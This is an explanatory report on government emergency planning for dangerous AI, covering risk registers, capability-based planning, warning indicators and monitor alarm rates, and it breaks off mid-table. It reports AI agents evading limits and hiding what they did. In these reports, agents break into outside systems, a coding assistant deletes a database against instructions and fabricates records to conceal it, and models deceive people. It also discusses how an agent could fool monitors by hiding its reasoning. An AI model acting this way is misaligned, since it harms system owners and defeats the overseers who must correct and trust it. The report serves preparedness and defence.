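# Emergency planning and collective action against the threat of superintelligence

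## What emergency planning for superintelligence means

Emergency planning for superintelligence means deciding, before a crisis, who will detect a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system, who will decide how to respond, and who will act and inform the public. It also means settling what powers and resources they will have. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No company has shown that it has built such a system, so most of the planning concerns weaker systems, including ones companies already train and run, and whether to build stronger ones.

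The field is young and borrows heavily from others. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the US federal government's readiness, takes its approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or date. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the American policy institute RAND, similarly argues that governments have to develop the tools for an AI crisis long before it arrives.

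### Superintelligence and the official "super intelligence"

US government documents now use a similar term, "Super Intelligence", to mean artificial intelligence in general. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* carries the full text. The order's third section applies the new term to exactly the technologies covered by the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, so it would include an engine that recommends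 films.

The order changes no statute and binds no private party, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's note *What's In A Name?* (2026). It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can change the statute. It is unclear whether the adviser met the deadline, because the order does not require the proposal to be published. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge.

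People who work in AI still use "superintelligence" to mean systems more capable than humans at every skill, according to the press survey in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* In an emergency, a foreign official who hears from Washington that a "super intelligence" has broken its limits should first ask what kind of system it is, because the phrase also fits any AI agent now on the market. A lawyer looking for shutdown powers must search the statutes for "artificial intelligence" rather than "superintelligence".

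### Loss of control, misuse and compute

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely recognised ways AI could cause a catastrophe. In misuse, a malicious person uses knowledge from an AI to help build a weapon of mass destruction. In loss of control, people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, which might then gather resources and copy itself. Zhang and colleagues define a catastrophe as an event with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, which is a much lower bar than human extinction.

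Misuse and loss of control call for different responses. Misuse involves a person whom the police can find and arrest, and the AI may have done exactly what that person asked. Arresting someone does not help with loss of control. The categories can also overlap. Wasil and colleagues consider a foreign actor who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The thief can then run the system on other machines, where the developer cannot shut it down.

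A smaller event, the control incident, is already familiar. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines it as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. (An agent is an AI system that can use software tools to pursue a goal.) "Uninstructed" excludes anything the operator or an attacker directed, so it is not a control incident when a criminal orders an agent to hack a bank. The July 2026 break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a control incident.

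Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. They measure the total for a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute appeals to planners because it is physical. Software can cross a border in minutes, but it has to run on chips, and large numbers of chips sit in buildings with owners and electricity bills. However, running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, so an escaped copy would not need a facility like the one that produced it.

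### Why some expect the danger to outrun lawmaking

The case for haste rests mainly on a feedback loop. If AI systems become good at AI research, they can help build systems that are even better at it. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, one generation of AI speeds up a company's research two to three times, and the next speeds it up about tenfold. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, took effect about three months after the governor signed it, which is quick for legislation. A company working at ten times the usual pace would do two and a half years of research in those three months. The managers in the scenario also fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them if they wait.

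The tenfold figure is an assumption, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Suppose that AI makes a share *p* of research work *s* times faster and does not speed up the rest. The overall speed-up is then 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If *s* is 10, research goes only 1.8 times faster when *p* is 0.5, and 5.3 times faster when *p* is 0.9. The overall speed-up therefore depends heavily on how long researchers must still wait for experiments to run on scarce compute. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a separate doubt in a 2025 essay. They argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy, and they would rather make society resilient than design policy around superintelligence.

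Wasil and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement but argue that a threat only has to be plausible to justify planning for it. Their scenarios rest on five assumptions, including that capabilities may advance faster than methods of control and that developers may be unable to determine an AI's goals. If all five are false, some of the threats become considerably less likely, but any one of them, if true, could create a risk worth preparing for. They add that scientists may not agree until an emergency is dangerously close.

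This seems right for cheap measures such as a staffed hotline or a yearly drill. It is weaker support for standing powers to close data centres, because knowing that a threat is plausible isn't enough to judge how much cost or intrusion it justifies. RAND's researchers suggest one way round the dispute by asking which "no regret" investments would benefit society whether or not the risk materialises.

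### Three aims that share a name

People use "emergency preparedness" for three different tasks. The first is preventing dangerous systems from being built or used. The second is responding to an incident by finding the system, stopping it and preserving the evidence. The third is keeping hospitals, power and payments working during the incident.

Zhang and colleagues say openly that they mean prevention. In their comparison with fire safety, they are more interested in building codes than in fire escapes. They recommend a policy under which a developer commits in advance to safeguards that apply once its model crosses a set threshold of dangerous capability. Wasil and colleagues cover prediction, detection and prevention, but also recommend response plans and drills. The American guidance of October 2026 is mostly about response inside a company.

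Confusing the aims leaves gaps that a planner may not notice. A country could require excellent safety tests and still have no official who can order a cloud provider to suspend a customer. The aims can also conflict. Suppose a rogue agent is running in a data centre that also hosts hospital records. Cutting the power is the fastest way to stop the agent, but the hospitals would immediately lose their records. Unless planners have already identified which customers share the building, the person who gives the order will learn of the conflict only afterwards.

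Work on continuity has the advantage of not requiring a theory of AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. The hospitals needed the same paper records and spare systems that they would need if an escaped AI had caused the disruption.

### The emergency-management cycle and where it may break

Emergency managers commonly divide their work into preparedness, warning, response and recovery, and use what they learn in recovery to prepare for the next emergency. China has written a version of this cycle into its Emergency Response Law. In 2025 TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, applied it to generative AI services, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The American guidance follows a similar order but is written for companies that train or evaluate AI agents.

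| Phase | China's Emergency Response Law | NIST, NSA and CISA's ten practices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparedness | Prevention and preparedness | Design technical controls; ready the organisation and its staff |
| Warning | Monitoring and early warning | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Response | Response and rescue | Collect and analyse evidence; mitigate and shut down the activity |
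| Recovery | Recovery and reconstruction | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Reporting | No separate phase | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; inform the public |

The recovery row shows how much the two differ in scale. In the Chinese law, recovery means rebuilding after a disaster, while in the American practices it means checking that the agents' containment works before switching them back on.

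Both versions are based on experience with floods, accidents and ordinary computer attacks, and it is uncertain how well that experience applies to AI. NIST held a workshop on the question in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST warned in its report that the usual incident-response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

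One of the participants' worries was that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The ordinary cycle gives officials time to meet between warning and response. If an agent can do its damage within minutes, someone must decide the first steps in advance and give the duty officer authority to take them. A planner can test this by timing a drill from the first alert to the first authorised action and comparing that with the time the agent would need.

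Unlike a flood, an AI can also study the defences against it. The AI in Wasil and colleagues' scenario can tell when evaluators are testing it. It finds weaknesses in the software that contains it and proposes improvements to that software, based on principles the scientists do not always understand. If a monitor detects nothing, the AI may be behaving well or hiding its behaviour, which is a reason to test the monitors themselves. Planners can draw on the experience of counter-terrorism and cybersecurity officers, who have long faced opponents who adapt, but those officers have much less experience with an opponent that also helps to build their defences.

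Firefighters can also put a cordon round a fire, whereas the safety team in the scenario fears that the system will copy itself to a remote data centre, which may belong to another company or be in another country. Switching off the original would not stop the copy, so responders who count the machines they have switched off may think they have finished while a copy is still running.

Recovery is the most doubtful phase because it assumes that the emergency ends with people still in charge. Wasil and colleagues take seriously the view that systems beyond human control could disempower humanity, which money for reconstruction would not reverse. This possibility shifts effort towards the early phases and makes false alarms easier to accept. If suspending a system costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion, suspension is worthwhile whenever the probability of that disaster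 exceeds one in a thousand. The same arithmetic could justify stopping almost anything on thin evidence, so planners try to agree in advance on triggers, the findings or events that start a set response.

### The objection that no response could work

Some people conclude from all this that emergency planning is pointless. They argue that a superintelligence would be better than its opponents at hacking, persuasion and planning. It would read any plan that less capable minds drew up, foresee the shutdown order, and probably behave well until the order could no longer stop it. RAND's researchers allow for this conclusion when they ask what safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

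Emergency planning is aimed at the earlier, weaker systems that people can still stop, and at the decision to stop before a stronger one exists. The objection may well be correct about a fully developed superintelligence that is already at large, and there is little point in a plan that assumes otherwise. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the threat could develop quickly, but warning signs appear before the process runs out of control. Evaluations show dangerous capabilities before the company puts the system to work on its own research, and some employees are alarmed. The company goes ahead because it fears a competitor, and the employees don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. A staffed hotline and an official with authority to intervene might have changed the outcome without anyone having to outwit a superintelligence.

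Emergency planning for superintelligence can work only if weaker systems come first, for long enough that people can act, and if their dangers are visible. A very fast feedback loop in AI development would shorten this period, and an AI that hid its abilities during tests would make the dangers harder to see. Planners can compensate to some degree by setting triggers well below the level of capability they fear, though this would cause more false alarms. A plan could also reassure people who ought to stop. For example, a government that counted on catching an escaped superintelligence might allow a company to build one. A plan should therefore state the level of capability beyond which planners no longer expect it to work.

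### From a warning to a task for governments

The best-known early warning was a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it contained no plan. Leading researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A year later, Wasil and colleagues examined the US federal government's emergency preparedness and noted that the National Preparedness Report did not mention AI-related risk.

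The call became more specific in September 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, an international group of experts, including the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang and the policy scholar Xue Lan, signed a statement urging governments to establish institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, and in April Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless judge that China's existing measures deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophe remains underdeveloped.

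The idea took a narrower form in the United States. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST add AI incidents to existing response doctrine and to the work of response teams. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that NIST presented the October 2026 practices as progress on that recommendation. The practices are voluntary and written mainly for companies whose agents misbehave during training or evaluation, a much less severe problem than the extinction risk that the 2023 signatories had in mind.

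## Choosing which emergencies to prepare for

A government has to think about many emergencies besides an agent misbehaving inside a company, and it can't prepare fully for all of them. Most governments choose using a risk register, a list of threats that officials rank by likelihood and impact. The main alternative is capability-based planning, in which officials work through many different scenarios without ranking them by likelihood and ask what the government would need to be able to do in each.

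### How the UK's risk register works

The UK keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it. The latest, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, a lead department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible, and scores its likelihood and impact from one to five. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the lowest likelihood band as below 0.2% and the highest as above 25%.

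This works well for floods and heatwaves, for which officials have decades of records, and it makes a named department responsible for each risk. The rules for getting onto the list are a problem for AI. A method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) requires a credible possibility that the risk will occur within two years. This generally means evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. (The paper also gives this minimum as 0.00001%, but that is one in ten million.) For attacks, officials can instead show that someone has the intent and capability to carry one out and that the country is vulnerable.

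The two-year horizon now applies only to malicious risks. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years, but even that is short for AI. Suppose experts expect a self-improving AI in about seven years, and passing a shutdown law and training people to use it would take six. The scenario would enter the register only about five years before the AI was expected, too late for the government to finish preparing.

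The 1-in-100,000 floor is probably easier to meet than the demand for evidence, because some forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe well above the floor. Under the method paper, officials may leave out a risk because "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess it", so a danger that nobody can estimate ends up off the list along with the negligible ones. The alternative route for attacks doesn't help much with loss of control, since there may be no human attacker whose intent the intelligence services could assess. Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a House of Lords committee makes a similar criticism, arguing that the UK would probably be poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

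The government also classifies AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The July edition kept that classification but added acute risks such as a failure of digital systems and a cyber attack on data infrastructure. The government defines an acute risk as a discrete event that requires a sudden emergency response, and an AI that escaped over a weekend would fit that definition.

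To add such a scenario, a department would have to submit a rationale with sources. Under the method paper, a cross-government group then considers whether the scenario has consequences that no existing entry captures, or is much more likely than similar entries. There is a reasonable case that loss of control meets the first criterion, because an AI system, unlike a flood or power cut, could copy itself to another country. Departments can also cite lessons from actual emergencies, which would now include the control incidents of 2026.

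### What the influenza plan missed

A country can put the right threat at the top of its risk register and still be badly prepared, as the UK was for COVID-19. From 2005 until just before the pandemic, UK officials described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* blames them for relying too heavily on that one scenario. In 2019 they assumed an influenza pandemic could kill 820,000 people, but any other emerging infectious disease would kill about 200. They had taken the lower figure from the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, although their scientific advisers had warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a new disease beyond that.

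Officials therefore had no scenario for any pandemic other than influenza. They also planned to cope with the illness rather than to prevent its spread, so they neglected testing, tracing and isolation. In the influenza plan, they did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus. Such spread made it much harder to find the people who needed to isolate.

A government could repeat the mistake with AI. If it prepared only for a foreign state using AI to attack the power grid, its officials would learn to identify and deter the attacker. If an AI then escaped on its own, they might spend the first day looking for an attacker who didn't exist.

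The inquiry recommended considering a wider range of scenarios instead of single worst cases. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office implementation report published in July, said that the government was reviewing its method to consider multiple scenarios and would apply the lessons from 2027.

### Capability-based planning, step by step

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the second method, which defence and homeland-security planners have used for years, to AI. One of the paper's examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, planners can ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal power could stop it. Mengesha and colleagues say that earlier work, such as RAND's on loss of control and Wasil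 and colleagues' on the US government, covers one class of threat in depth and leaves out the rest.

They start with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyber attacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no distinctions, which they call axes, and look for a scenario to fit every combination. This gives 2³ = 8 scenarios per class.

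| Threat class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Access to the AI concentrated or diffuse | Harm tangible or intangible | AI has improved itself or has not |
| Power concentration | Outcome intended or unintended | Actor authorised or not | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| AI and biology | Outcome intended or unintended | Actor authorised or not | Access concentrated or diffuse |
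| AI and cyber | Outcome intended or unintended | Access concentrated or diffuse | AI acts alone or a human approves |

The design should produce 32 scenarios, but the paper's total is 28 in one place and 29 in another. When several scenarios fit a combination, the researchers take the most severe. They rate severity, *S*, as 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for an existential one.

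Next they list 65 response capabilities, each of which pairs a function with a target. For example, "contain × compute" means that the government can cut off the compute an AI is using. The list describes the capabilities a government would need, so a separate audit would have to establish which of them a particular government has.

Raters then judge every capability against every scenario. They answer three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

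- *Applicable* (*A*): does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- *Deployable* (*D*): could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- *Necessary* (*N*): would the response fail without it, because no realistic substitute exists?

They also give two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness, *E*, runs from 1 for a negligible effect to 3 for a major change in the course of the crisis. Externalities, *X*, measure the harm done by the response itself, from 1 if it takes only money and effort to 3 if the harm lasts for years or falls on people whom the AI barely threatened.

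Timing affects most of these judgements. An order to a cloud provider is useless before anyone knows that a model has escaped or after every copy has moved abroad. Raters therefore divide the scenario into points in time and find the earliest one at which the action is needed, a well-meaning government would know to take it, and it could still reach its target. They rate effectiveness, necessity and externalities as if the government acted at that point.

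The last step is to choose a decision rule. A capability's score under a rule is the fraction of scenarios that meet the rule's condition.

| Rule | Condition in each scenario | Capabilities it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-regret | *A* = 1, *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2 | Those that help without backfiring |
| Decisive-only | *E* = 3 and *X* ≤ 2 | Those that change the outcome |
| Do-no-harm | *E* ≥ 2 and *X* = 1 | Those that cost only money and effort |
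| Load-bearing | *N* = 1 and *E* ≥ 2 | Those with no substitute |
| Worst-case | *N* = 1, *E* ≥ 2 and *S* = 3 | Those with no substitute in an existential crisis |

A milder version of the last rule, called "insurance", also counts global catastrophes, so its condition is *S* ≥ 2.

### A worked example with invented ratings

Suppose a government can afford to staff a hotline to frontier developers or to create a power to order data centres to cut off a customer, but not both. The scenarios and ratings below are invented. The table omits *D* because neither rule compared here uses it.

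| Invented scenario | *S* | Hotline | Cut-off order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals run a stolen model in a data centre that also serves hospitals | 1 | *A*=1, *N*=0, *E*=2, *X*=1 | *A*=1, *N*=0, *E*=2, *X*=3 |
| A terrorist releases a virus designed with AI | 2 | *A*=1, *N*=0, *E*=2, *X*=1 | *A*=0 |
| An escaped AI attacks power grids from one cloud provider | 2 | *A*=1, *N*=0, *E*=2, *X*=1 | *A*=1, *N*=1, *E*=3, *X*=2 |
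| A self-improving AI spreads across many data centres | 3 | *A*=1, *N*=0, *E*=2, *X*=1 | *A*=1, *N*=1, *E*=3, *X*=3 |

Under the no-regret rule, the hotline meets the condition in all four scenarios and scores 4/4 = 1. The cut-off order scores 1/4 = 0.25, because it is irrelevant once the virus is loose and does severe harm in the first and last scenarios, to hospital patients in one and the wider economy in the other.

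The worst-case rule counts only the last scenario. The hotline scores 0 because officials could call the companies without it, while the cut-off order scores 1/4 = 0.25 because nothing else would stop the AI. The ranking reverses even though the ratings are the same.

The result is also fragile. If the raters decided that officials had no other way to reach the developers in the last scenario, the hotline's *N* would become 1 and the two capabilities would tie under the worst-case rule. That rule also ignores externalities, so a government that follows it still has to decide separately how much damage it will accept when it uses the power. The lowest externality score includes any amount of spending, so even a ruinously expensive capability can count as "no-regret", and the government has to consider its budget afterwards.

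### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of their 65 capabilities, with at most two people rating each. They call the results illustrative and treat the specific ranking as tentative.

In the pilot, getting government institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, getting institutions to act fell to 0.04 (about one of 28 scenarios), while containing an AI where it is deployed rose to 0.32 (about nine of 28). Coordination is almost always useful but rarely stops the crisis by itself.

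Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings stay this stable, a government could start work before agreeing on how likely the threats are or how much risk to accept. But the agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because every rule in the table requires an effectiveness of at least 2 and uses the same few people's ratings. A mistake about effectiveness would therefore affect every column.

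In some loss-of-control scenarios, raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so the response would fail if any one of those 12 were missing. If each had a 90% chance of working, and their failures were independent, the chance of all 12 working would be only 28% (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). However, the raters also counted a capability as necessary if other indispensable measures depended on it, which raises the count. The 12 may therefore represent a few long chains of action rather than 12 separate requirements. Planners should map those chains before deciding what to buy.

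Governments would also find it hard to improvise. The pilot measured how often a scenario called for a capability that a competent government could not assemble in time. The rate was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration. It was lower for biology (38%) and cyber attacks (36%), where existing health and security agencies can do part of the work. These figures support preparing early for loss of control, even for someone who thinks a biological attack is more likely.

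The researchers found that the capabilities required only in existential scenarios were all for containing compute, models, deployments and infrastructure. Insurance against the worst cases might therefore consist of a short list of powers. But only seven scenarios counted as existential, and 52 capabilities remain unrated.

Rating every combination of the 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would be a large job, because there are 1,820 pairs and each needs several judgements from more than one expert. The researchers suggest that language models could do some of the rating once people have checked the models' ratings against those of experts. Even a complete matrix would not show when to act, because the method does not set triggers.

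The UK can already do this work through its National Capabilities Assessment, which covers 23 response capabilities. In 2026, officials set up a team to challenge its findings for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues call the assessment the only current route to UK preparedness for an acute AI crisis. But according to the Cabinet Office, officials use it to test preparedness against a set of reasonable worst-case scenarios, much like those in the register. Unless someone adds a sudden loss of control over AI to that set, the assessment could find all 23 capabilities adequate without anyone checking who can stop an escaped AI.

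### Degrees of loss of control

"Loss of control" covers events of very different sizes, so planners also need to decide which to prepare for. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, draws 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works by academics, think tanks and governments. Existing definitions varied too much to reconcile, so the researchers compared the scenarios by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). They then divided loss of control into three degrees.

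| Degree | What happens | Main task for planners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold US agencies use for a national-level event | Let the company respond, and learn from it |
| Bounded | Great damage that is difficult, but not impossible, to contain | Prepare a national response |
| Strict | Human extinction, which is permanent | Prevent it |

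The tasks in the right-hand column are inferences from the definitions. A national response plan is most useful for bounded loss of control, where the damage is serious but people can still contain it. Strict loss of control is by definition unrecoverable, so a capability chosen under Mengesha and colleagues' worst-case rule helps only if officials use it before the outcome is settled.

The degrees are harder to apply during an event than afterwards. An agent that has copied itself to one outside computer might be a deviation that engineers soon fix, or the start of something much worse. Officials who wait for the economic damage to reach the national threshold may lose the hours when containment is easy. They should classify an event by how it could develop. Early on, persistence is probably a better guide than economic damage, because engineers can check whether they can still switch the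 system off long before anyone can count the damage.

Apollo Research also offers a way to find scenarios without predicting what future AI will be able to do. Planners look at where an organisation uses an AI, what tools the AI has, and what it may do without approval. An AI that can change settings in a power station deserves a scenario whether or not anyone thinks it is close to superintelligence. The researchers also treat military systems and AI research as high-stakes.

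The 12 scenarios come from published work, so they omit whatever that work missed. Mengesha and colleagues' grid can reveal combinations that nobody has written about, but persistence is not one of its axes. A planner could use both by filling in the grid and then checking that it includes some harms that are easy to interrupt and some that are not.

### How a bad scenario set shows itself

In the 2000s the US government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to draw up a national list of capabilities. Twelve of the 15 concerned terrorism. If planners count every scenario equally, a capability that helps only against terrorists scores 12/15 = 0.8, while one that is vital in all three of the other scenarios scores 0.2. Terrorism then gets four times as much weight as the other emergencies combined, without anyone having to argue that it is four times as important.

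The simplest check is to sort the scenarios by cause and count each group. Planners can then remove one group at a time and recalculate the ranking. If removing the terrorism scenarios changes the top capabilities, the ranking depends on how many of those scenarios someone chose to write.

Another sign of trouble is a scenario for which no capability on the list is indispensable, such as "Winning the AGI Race" in the pilot. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) Mengesha and colleagues think that either their list has a gap or the problem isn't really one for emergency response.

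Their own library is also skewed in some ways. They preferred scenarios with clear trigger events, which leaves out a slow loss of human influence, and they chose the more severe scenario whenever several fitted. They also compared the library with five possible worlds for 2030 that the UK's Government Office for Science had described. Every scenario fitted at least two of these worlds, but most suited a world of rapid AI progress and few suited the slowest one. A government that expects slow progress should add its own scenarios before relying on the ranking.

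A good set of scenarios also goes out of date. The American scenarios kept shaping the capability list long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on developments that would prompt a review. A real incident can prompt one too. If responders needed to do something that isn't on the list, planners should add the missing scenario and rate the capabilities again.

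## Recognising warning signs and reporting incidents

Once planners have chosen their scenarios, they have to work out how to notice one beginning. Intelligence services use a method called indications and warning, which American analysts developed after the Second World War to get early notice of missile launches and troop build-ups. Analysts start with the feared event and list the steps that would probably come before it. Each step is an indicator to watch for, and evidence that it is happening is called an indication.

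Cyber defenders later borrowed the method. *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents* (Lilly, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) recommended it because NATO members and agencies were mostly reacting to attacks that had already happened. MeriTalk's *INSA Releases Framework for Better Cyber Threat Sharing* describes a version published by an American intelligence trade association, in which analysts break an expected attack down into indicators they can monitor continuously.

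### What to watch for, and who can see it

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply the method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They propose seven indicators. The last column below is an inference from the signs they describe.

| Indicator | Possible sign | Who is best placed to see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheming: covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent records of the AI's reasoning | Developer, outside testers |
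| Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with the target's susceptibility | Users, companies that deploy the AI |
| Deception: creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use | Outside testers, deploying companies |
| Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown or correction | Old behaviour returning after a safety update | Developer |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections or requests for permissions | Developer, cloud provider, owner of the system it enters |
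| Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting | Meeting a target by harmful means | Deploying companies, users |
| Drift: safety weakening over time | Model changes that nobody logged | Developer, deploying companies |

No single observer can see everything in the table. A developer can read an agent's records, but the owner of an outside system has better evidence of what the agent did there. Outside testers sometimes notice what both have missed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models it was testing had deceived real people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it helped GitHub notify those people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, a testing company, found that OpenAI models had broken into a real website after someone mistakenly gave them internet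 access.

A government therefore needs one office that receives all these observations. In 1962, American analysts who followed Berlin and those who followed Latin America worked largely separately. Few of them connected the odd Soviet behaviour they were seeing until the missiles were found in Cuba.

### From separate signs to a warning level

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine the indications into six levels:

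- *Level 0:* nobody has observed any indications.
- *Level 1:* indications appear only in research or controlled evaluations.
- *Level 2:* there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator.
- *Level 3:* incidents form a consistent pattern across deployments, or two or more indicators appear in the same system.
- *Level 4:* incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, the AI conceals its behaviour strategically, or measurable harm occurs.
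- *Level 5:* the means of control have failed, correction doesn't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale.

The levels give engineers and ministers a common scale, but they are hard to apply to a single event. In one of the report's cases, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025, despite instructions to change nothing, and then invented more than 4,000 user records that hid the deletion. This was an isolated incident in real use, which suggests level 2. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception and rudimentary self-preservation in it, which suggests level 3. It also involved concealment and harm, which appear under level 4. Two analysts could reasonably disagree by two levels, so a government that adopts the scale needs worked examples and a rule for incidents that fit more than one level.

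The line between research and real use is also less clear than the scale assumes. In several incidents in 2026, agents reached other people's computers during a developer's internal evaluation. Read literally, the scale places these events at level 1, although the owners of those computers had never agreed to take part in an experiment. A better test would be whether the agent affected anything outside the developer's control.

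Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. They warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in large-scale use, which is a good reason to start responding at level 2 or 3.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a week, and the agent breaks its limits in one out of every 10,000, or 10 tasks in total. In this invented example, the developer's monitor catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks. Many people would call such a monitor accurate.

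Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 tasks a week, 10 of which are harmful. It will flag 9 of the harmful tasks and 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Only 9 of its 1,009 alarms are real, which is 0.9%. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the developer needs about 13 full-time staff, who will spend nearly all their time on harmless tasks. After a few weeks, they may well stop looking carefully.

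A developer could add a second monitor with the same accuracy. The first might read the agent's written reasoning, while the second records network traffic. The result depends on how the developer combines them.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Both monitors, independent errors | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
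| Both monitors, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 8.1 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Either monitor, independent errors | 9.9 | 1,990 | 0.5% |

An alarm is about 50 times more likely to be real after two independent signals than after one. A real case is 90 times as likely as a harmless one to set off each monitor (0.9/0.01), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds that the case is real by 90. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 0.009 after one alarm (a probability of about 0.9%) and 0.81 after two (45%).

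Almost all of that gain disappears if the monitors make the same mistakes. Two monitors that both read the agent's own account of its work are not independent, and an agent that hid its reasoning could fool both. Requiring agreement also means the developer misses about two real cases a week instead of one. A sensible compromise is to let one alarm trigger a minor, reversible step, such as pausing the task and saving the logs, and to call a manager if the second monitor also raises an alarm.

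Even then, more than half of the alarms are false, but officials should not wait until there is no doubt. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to argue that planners should not rely on getting unambiguous warning. A 45% chance that an agent has escaped is ample reason to wake the duty officer, but not to cut off a whole data centre.

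### How a report reached the Australian government

The breach of an Australian health portal in June 2026 shows what can happen before news of an incident reaches the first official who can act on it. OpenAI researchers had asked an internal agent to study medical spending. The agent got around blocks on a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed most of the following timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that ministers later tabled.

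| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
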